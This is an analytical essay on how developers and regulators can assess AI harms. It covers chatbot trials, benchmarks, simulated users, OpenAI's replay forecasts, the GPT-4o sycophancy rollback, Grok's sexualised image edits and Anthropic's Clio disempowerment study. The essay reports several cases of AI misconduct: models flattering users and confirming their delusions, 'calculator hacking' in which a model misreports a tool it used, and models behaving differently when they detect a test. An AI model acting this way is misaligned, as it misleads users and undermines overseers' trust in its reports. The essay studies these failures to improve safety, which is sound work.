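In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

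Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their social lives more. This is a correlation, since participants were not randomly assigned a view of Replika. The impact score measured only the size of the effect, so a person who found the chatbot very helpful to their relationships got the same score as one who found it very harmful. People who see a chatbot as more humanlike may therefore be more strongly influenced by it, but the finding does not show that the influence is bad.

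These two experiments are mildly reassuring about short daily use by ordinary adults, but much less informative about the people who worry an assessor most. Participants in Fang and colleagues' study averaged about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a study of 981 people would include about one such case, and the averages would not reveal it. At that rate, a product with hundreds of millions of users would seriously harm hundreds of thousands of people.

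Measuring the effect of heavy use would require randomly assigning how much people use the model. Pushing people into hours of daily use would be hard to justify, but a developer could offer reminders or time limits to a random half of its heaviest users and see whether they became less lonely. Until someone does this, the link between heavy use and loneliness is a reasonable basis for checking how heavy users are doing, since heavy use can be a warning sign of loneliness without causing it. For the same reason, the link is weak evidence that a time limit would make them better off.

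## What can a developer find out before release?

Before release, a developer can learn much more about a model than about how people will use it. Testers can check directly for dangerous abilities. A developer that already runs a similar product can forecast how often a new model will misbehave, usually to within a factor of two. Very rare failures, new kinds of use and people's reactions to an answer are much harder to predict.

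### What depends little on the use mix

Developers can answer some questions before release because the answers don't depend on who uses the product. For example, testers can try to get a model to break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen, since whether it can do so depends on the model and its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, covering cyber, chemical and biological capabilities among others, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Finding a dangerous capability is stronger evidence than failing to find one, because real attackers may be more persistent than the testers.

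A developer can also check for leaked training data before release. A model sometimes repeats text from its training data word for word, including private details. The developer holds that data, so it can search the model's answers for matches and fix a leak without knowing how many people would have come across it. The developer also knows how much electricity and computing time it used for training, but the energy needed to answer questions grows with the number of conversations, which it does not yet know.

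For most other harms, the developer at least needs a list of likely uses.

### Listing harms with a language model's help

In Johnson and Heidari's classroom exercise, students tended to notice the harms that their form covered. Developers can use a language model to look for others. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that takes a short description of an AI system and a list of ways it could go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified job applicant. The tool uses GPT-3 to list people who might be affected. It then pairs each person with each error and writes the start of a story, which crowdworkers and GPT-3 complete by describing a harm.

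For five systems, this produced 4,113 examples of harm. Crowdworkers and GPT-3 together came up with a wider variety than either did alone. Nine responsible AI professionals reviewed the results and found harms they thought they would have missed, but warned that sifting through such a long list could be demanding.

Each of the five systems had one job, such as screening loan applications or diagnosing disease, and gave yes-or-no answers. A chatbot's developer has no such narrow description to enter into the tool. In pilot runs, when a story left out how people would use the system's output, both the crowdworkers and GPT-3 described possible bad uses instead of harmful consequences. So the tool would probably need a list of the chatbot's uses first.

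In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to list possible uses of facial recognition. They gave it the name of the technology and 46 areas of life, such as education. GPT-4 proposed uses, dropped those it classified as unrealistic, and sorted the rest by their risk category under the EU's AI Act. The list covered 96% of the uses the researchers had found in a literature review, and compliance experts judged 94.5% of the risk labels correct.

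Facial recognition is much narrower than a chatbot, though, and Herdel and colleagues did not aim for a complete list. Dropping uses that seem unrealistic removes nonsense, but it could also remove a strange use that people later take up. To apply the formula for expected harm, even a developer with a complete list would still have to estimate how common and how harmful each use is.

Many developers do not publish even a basic list of intended uses or risks. Herdel and colleagues cite an analysis by Liang and colleagues of 32,000 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The sections on intended uses and on risks and limitations were filled in on only 17–23% of the cards. Hugging Face hosts many small projects, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest companies.

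### Benchmarks and adversarial testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule that produces a result such as the share of answers that pass. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave. Both methods can show that a failure is possible, but they usually don't show how common it will be, because testers often choose prompts for being difficult or dangerous rather than typical. A good score can also mislead, as Bean and colleagues found when they compared models' medical exam results with how well people used the same models.

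A test can overstate harm too. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their prompt required it to answer with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and banned clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reports two studies of how much such details affected the results.

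Researchers gave five models the same asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. When the models could answer freely, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 picked emergency care 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, Gemini 3.1 Pro never, and the two Claude models every time.

The second study tested six models on 60 of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, and requiring a letter had the opposite effect. Only four of the cases were clear emergencies.

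| Format | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 cases | Urgency underestimated, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter answer | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Every error in the 50% figure was a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. But the answers typically told the patient to get medical care the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. Two language models had to turn this advice into a single letter. A doctor checked a sample of 23 answers, many chosen because they were hard to score, and rated 20 as safe.

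These results show that a developer should not use a benchmark's failure rate as an estimate of harm without trying other formats. The researchers recommend letting the model ask questions and giving scripted answers to them. The results do not show that chatbots are safe at triage. The emergency figures rest on four cases, the researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and having to choose a letter may change a model's advice as well as its score.

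### Simulated users

A script cannot include an answer to every question a model might ask, so developers often have another language model play the user. The developer describes a person and a task and gets thousands of complete conversations at little cost, but simulated users are easier to deal with than people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. In this benchmark, an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. People and simulators played the customer with the same agent, which succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

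The simulators tended to give all the details at the start and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues also scored each simulator out of 100 for how closely it resembled people. The score averaged four measures of behaviour, one of how often the agent succeeded and one of how the user rated the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

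Better models did not reliably simulate people more accurately. Zhou and colleagues also instructed GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in their study. On 50 tasks, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and found that its success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer.

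Seshadri and colleagues then chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty and recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. The simulator seemed to understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent that can do a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so choosing tasks with five failures will include some that the agent can sometimes do.

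This problem does not explain the differences between groups of participants, because they all received tasks from the same pool. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer that tested only with simulated users could easily miss that its product works worse for some people.

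The participants in both studies were playing a role. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead used 1,000 real chatbot conversations from 16 domains, including health and job applications, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. The simulated users again tended to reveal more about themselves and give more positive feedback than real users. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when playing a detailed character. Revealing more than real users do is a serious weakness for testing medical advice, because Bean and colleagues' participants often went wrong by leaving information out.

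Simulated users are still useful for finding faults cheaply and comparing versions of a product. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to check whether the main conclusions hold.

### Trials with people

Unlike a benchmark, a randomised trial with volunteers, such as Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, can show whether people understand an answer and whether it changes their decision.

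However, trials are slow and expensive. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35–40 minutes for four conversations. At that pace, 10,000 conversations would take about 1,600 hours of participants' time. Effects that build up over weeks take even longer to measure. A developer also cannot ethically expose people in a crisis to a chatbot that might make things worse, and paid volunteers are unlikely to reveal how someone with bad intentions would use the product. It makes sense to save trials for important uses where people's reactions matter most, such as medical advice.

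### Replaying old conversations

A developer with an existing product can test a new model on past conversations rather than inventing users. OpenAI takes a past conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for known kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often they will occur after release, then repeats the measurement on conversations with the released model.

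*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four model releases and 20 kinds of behaviour. For behaviours that became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The older test, which OpenAI was using in launch decisions, was therefore little better than chance. Replay's median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

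Replay did less well against a simple forecast that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer on 11 of 20 behaviours but no more accurate on average. It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know beforehand which those will be.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay setup and the live product. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore caused only modest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

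That is encouraging, given how much the mix of ChatGPT uses changes over a year. But the study covered successive models in one product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that replay would still work if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded. There may be no relevant conversations to replay for a new feature. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files and people who had opted out of sharing data.

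Replay also stops at the model's reply. It can estimate how often the model misbehaves, but not how often users believe the reply or are harmed by it.

A developer without its own logs can use public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Forecasts from the public data are accurate enough to help outside researchers as well.

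Models also have difficulty telling replayed conversations from real ones. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all conventional tests. Models may behave differently when a conversation appears to be a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional tests for scheming and cheating, depending on the type of test.

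### Failures too rare to see

OpenAI says replay cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Any method that waits for failures to appear has a similar limit, which depends on the number of tests. If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

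(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 10,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 30,000 failures a day at 100 million conversations a day. The rate could also be zero, since the tests only set an upper limit. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the developer recognises every failure. If a new use made up 1% of conversations after release but was missing from the tests, the 10,000 clean results would provide no direct evidence about those million conversations a day.

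Researchers have found ways to learn about rare failures from fewer tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test to the most dangerous one in a much larger set, using the relationship

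log(1/n) = a × s + b, where s = −log(−log p)

Here only one prompt in n has a probability of p or higher of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test, then solve for p at a larger n. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts could help a developer decide whether it needs stronger safeguards, but they are too imprecise to predict how many people will be harmed.

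Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single prompt. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from it. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the copy. This needs 10–20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly.

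Their results also show that testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful behavior. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when asked each one once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

With either method, a developer still needs to know what people will ask. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and in their misuse experiments a language model wrote both sets. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude.

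### Staged release

A developer can also release the new model to a small share of users first. The developer then sees real conversations, including uses that nobody predicted, and a bad model reaches fewer people. If a million conversations at this stage produced no failures, the plausible maximum in the example above would fall from 30,000 failures a day to about 300. But the developer has to measure the right thing, and harms that build up slowly may not appear in time. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

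OpenAI ran a small test of this kind before releasing a GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025, but still missed a serious problem. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

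Before release, OpenAI tested the model's maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests focused mainly on malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Staff tried the model, and a small number of users compared it with the existing version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

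The test results generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The trial relied partly on the same ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people.

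OpenAI wrote that people had also started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. But OpenAI could have found this risk without usage logs. It had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Even without knowing how many people would ask for advice, testers could have checked whether the model endorsed bad decisions.

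By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and give feedback.

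## Could the abuse of Grok's image editing have been assessed in advance?

The abuse could largely have been assessed in advance. Before release, a tester could have checked whether Grok would undress people in photographs, and this kind of abuse was already well known. Predicting how many people would ask for it was much harder.

This case is simpler than medical advice because the harm depends less on what users do with the output. Making a sexual image of someone without their consent already wrongs that person, and Grok posted such images publicly.

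### Eleven days of images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into Musk's social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, The Independent reported. Many used it to undress or sexualise people, including children. By 31 December, the detection company Copyleaks was finding about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the part of Grok's output it monitored, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

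The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The campaign group drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X, then classified the sample with AI assistance and manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, which gives about 3 million when applied to all 4.6 million.

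The figure of 23,000 for children is based on only about 100 sampled images, since each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. Sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. The 3 million is based on far more images, so its margin of error is only about 1%. Both ranges assume that the group classified every image correctly, and mistakes about people's ages could easily affect the figure for children more than sampling error does.

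The estimate of 3 million sexualised images included images of people in underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the images may therefore show people who had agreed to the edit or were already wearing swimwear in the original.

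Other counts were lower. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (AI Forensics, 2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. The three teams counted different things, but all found that such images were a large share of what Grok posted.

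None of these figures is a count of illegal images. "Sexualised image of a child" is a research category here, and it can include pictures, such as a child in swimwear, that don't meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Some coverage treats the two as the same. For example, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images. Regulators have been more careful and write that some of the content "may amount to" such material. Some of it was probably well past the legal threshold. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

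### X's response

In its early response, X put the responsibility on users, announcing that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that Grok's own account had posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards". That post is weak evidence of what had gone wrong, because a chatbot can generate such a sentence without having any information about its safeguards.

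X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, but Engadget reported that the standalone app could still undress people. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X continues to host CSAM content*. Robins-Early (2026) reported in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* that Musk has denied being aware that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images".

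Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026. Their central claim, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, is that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. X replied with a long statement about protecting children, and no court has yet ruled on the claim. If the states are right, a better forecast of misuse might not have helped, since the company would have expected the misuse and released the feature anyway.

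### Three reports without Grok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on the platform a "low risk item" because it said its controls were managing the risk.

This rating covered the spread of material on X, so it doesn't show that X had judged an image editor to be safe. A tool that lets users create the material there is a new source of risk. The more telling weakness is that X thought about children mainly as users. According to Vergnolle, the reports mostly dealt with age checks and minors' access to the platform. But the children in Grok's images were third parties, and a child without an X account could be harmed just as badly.

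X had been deploying Grok in various ways since 2024, including to generate images, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). X could still argue that an annual report cannot cover a feature that launches after the report is finished, but the law also provides for extra assessments between annual reports. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X made one before deploying Grok's functions.

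The duty to assess risks covers a platform's own service and its related systems, so a company could try to exclude a chatbot by treating it as a separate product. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that Grok comes in three variants. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in both cases.

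Her conclusion is convincing for the Grok account on X, where people requested the images and Grok published them. It is less obvious for the standalone app, which people can use without posting anything on X. Her full study is forthcoming, and the Commission has not ruled on the question. British law makes a similar distinction. It regulates an AI-made image that a user shares on a platform like any other post, but it does not cover some chatbots that people use one-to-one, as Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains.

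An assessor does not need to wait for the legal answer, because a tool that can publish images on X can harm people through X no matter which company runs it.

### Two open investigations

The Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026. It said the risks "seem to have materialised" and that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced them. The case was still open in early December, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether the law works.

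Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok directly in February and March, using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026).

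Ofcom narrowed the case in October, according to the update in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts without a confirmed adult age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the part of the investigation about X's duties on content harmful to children, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. The investigation still covers intimate image abuse, child sexual abuse material and the quality of X's illegal-content risk assessment. As of that update, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding on these, but it intended to publish another before the end of 2026.

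### What the EU now bans

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps built to make such material, often called nudification apps, and can also cover general-purpose systems.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a developer breaks the ban in either of two situations:

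- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Under the second condition, a developer must consider what users will predictably do and cannot avoid the ban just by stating a harmless purpose. The law's introductory text suggests safeguards such as training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. These need not be perfect, but they should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

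The ban covers less than the public objected to. It excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so many of the swimwear images of adults among the 3 million would probably have been outside it.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps has barely begun. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). On the first day, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were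 still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026).

### Users' choices or missing safeguards?

X's statement about consequences implies that the harm came from the people who asked for the images. This is partly true, because the same editing tool can brighten a holiday photograph and nobody had to use it for abuse. The scale was also hard to foresee. Grok posted its images publicly, so users could see and copy what others had made, and a test with a few volunteers would probably not have shown that about half of the output would be sexualised.

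If that were the whole explanation, an assessment at the developer stage could do little more than list the risk, and limiting the harm would depend mainly on monitoring after release. X did badly at that too. Copyleaks spotted the pattern two days after launch, but X took 11 days to restrict the feature and 16 to add the technical limits. OpenAI, by comparison, changed the instructions of its sycophantic GPT-4o update two days after finishing the release. Punishing users is also a poor remedy for this harm, because by then the image exists and other people may have copied it.

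The competing explanation is that this was a familiar kind of abuse and X released the feature without ordinary safeguards against it. There is strong evidence that it was familiar. There were websites dedicated to undressing people in photographs. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says that the problem of nonconsensual AI-made sexual images on X extended far beyond Grok, and that X blocked his organisation's research on it. X had also described child sexual abuse material as an area where people try to get around controls.

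There is less evidence on how much the safeguards would have helped. X added technical limits within about two weeks, so they were feasible, but the September findings suggest they only partly worked. The published counts end on or before 9 January, so they don't measure how far the 14 January limits reduced the number of images.

Even so, this explanation fits the case better, and it makes an assessment at the developer stage manageable. The developer did not know the number of conversations or the share that would be abusive, both terms in the formula for expected harm. But nearly every sexual image of a real person who has not consented is harmful, sometimes severely. Blocking these images also takes very little away from legitimate users, unlike blocking health questions. The developer therefore needed to know only whether Grok would make such images, which a tester could have found out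 in an afternoon.

A staged release would have been a useful second check. About 0.5% of the images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were sexualised images of children. If a small trial had produced such images at the same rate, a random sample of 600 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. But people in the trial might have behaved better than the public did, so finding none would have been only mildly reassuring.

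Swimwear edits are harder to assess in advance. A person may want to see themselves in a bikini before buying it, while someone else may make the same edit to humiliate a colleague. The image alone does not show whether the person in it agreed. A developer could refuse all such edits of real people, or ask for proof of consent and accept that some users will lie. Whether these edits cause harm depends much more on who is asking and why, so reports from the people depicted are an important source of evidence after release.

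Testing also has legal and ethical limits. To avoid using a real person's photograph without consent, Mantzarlis's team tested ten nudifier sites with an AI-generated picture. None rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude image for free. But because the person did not exist, the test could not show whether the sites would have refused a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests legal protection for testers who use real photographs that people have donated for this purpose. Tests for child abuse material are even more restricted, and the EU ban allows them only where national law provides a defence. A developer can still learn a lot by testing with photographs of consenting adults. If the system readily undresses them, the developer should not assume that it will refuse photographs of children.

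## What do conversation logs reveal about harm?

Conversation logs can show how often warning signs appear, on which topics, and what users and chatbots say around them. They seldom show whether anyone was harmed, since few people return to a chat to report how things turned out. In a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than one in a thousand contained the most common severe warning sign. Rates differed so much between topics that a shift in what people talk about could noticeably raise the overall rate even if the model stayed the same.

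### Studying chats without reading them

Chatbots receive too many messages for staff to read them all. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. Reading chats also intrudes on users' privacy and can upset the staff who do it.

Anthropic built a system called Clio that uses language models to read conversations. Staff see descriptions of large groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) combines the Clio system with a screening step and severity ratings to look for one family of harms.

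1. A small, cheap model screens the conversations and drops those that are clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests.
2. A stronger model reads each remaining conversation and rates it from "none" to "severe", using a written description of each level.
3. The model summarises what the user and the chatbot did, leaving out private details.
4. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
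5. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Another model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could still identify a person, or even a small village or business.

Grouping conversations can reveal uses that a fixed list of topics would miss because nobody thought to look for them. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines, a pattern that is hard to see in any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49.

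To test how well Clio groups chats by topic, researchers ran it on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. It recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real chats are probably messier. To test privacy, they audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. That result may not hold against someone trying to extract private details from Clio's output, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to do this.

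Sharma and colleagues checked the severity ratings separately by having a person label 50 conversations on seven measures and comparing the 350 labels with Claude Opus 4.5's. The model chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient standard for counting severe cases, because a moderate case that the model rates severe still counts as agreement. In another test, the screening step wrongly dropped about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe.

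### Beliefs, judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues applied this procedure to 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer product, sampled between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Someone's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects.

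They also rated four amplifying factors that might make disempowerment more likely. The table combines the paper's definitions with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Measure | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user routinely lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
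| Action distortion potential | The user hands many decisions to Claude, in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Amplifying factor: vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Amplifying factor: attachment | The user's sense of self depends on Claude | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Amplifying factor: reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
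| Amplifying factor: authority projection | The user submits to Claude as a master or a god | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

In one group of severe reality distortion cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In a group about value judgments, Claude called users' partners "narcissistic" or "toxic" and told the users to leave. In a group about actions, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

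Users usually asked for these answers and seldom pushed back. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily gave up their own judgment and that Claude obliged instead of redirecting them. A developer can still address this by training the model to redirect people. Disempowerment potential was generally more common when amplifying factors were more severe, so these factors could help a developer find the conversations that most need attention.

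Rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

### Signs that something actually happened

Some users said in the chat that they had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. Sharma and colleagues call this actualized disempowerment. They found signs of it for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). They found none for value judgments.

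These figures are about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and about a fiftieth of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential. So counting every warning sign as harm would greatly overstate the harm that the logs record.

The recorded cases could still be serious. Users had ended relationships, lost money or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Users who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most users with distorted beliefs expressed no regret and kept those beliefs.

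Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably lower bounds, because people may not realise that they have been misled, or may not tell Claude if they do. That is plausible only if the classifier rarely flags harm where there was none, and the team had a handful of confirmed examples to check it against.

### Could the classifier be flagging good advice?

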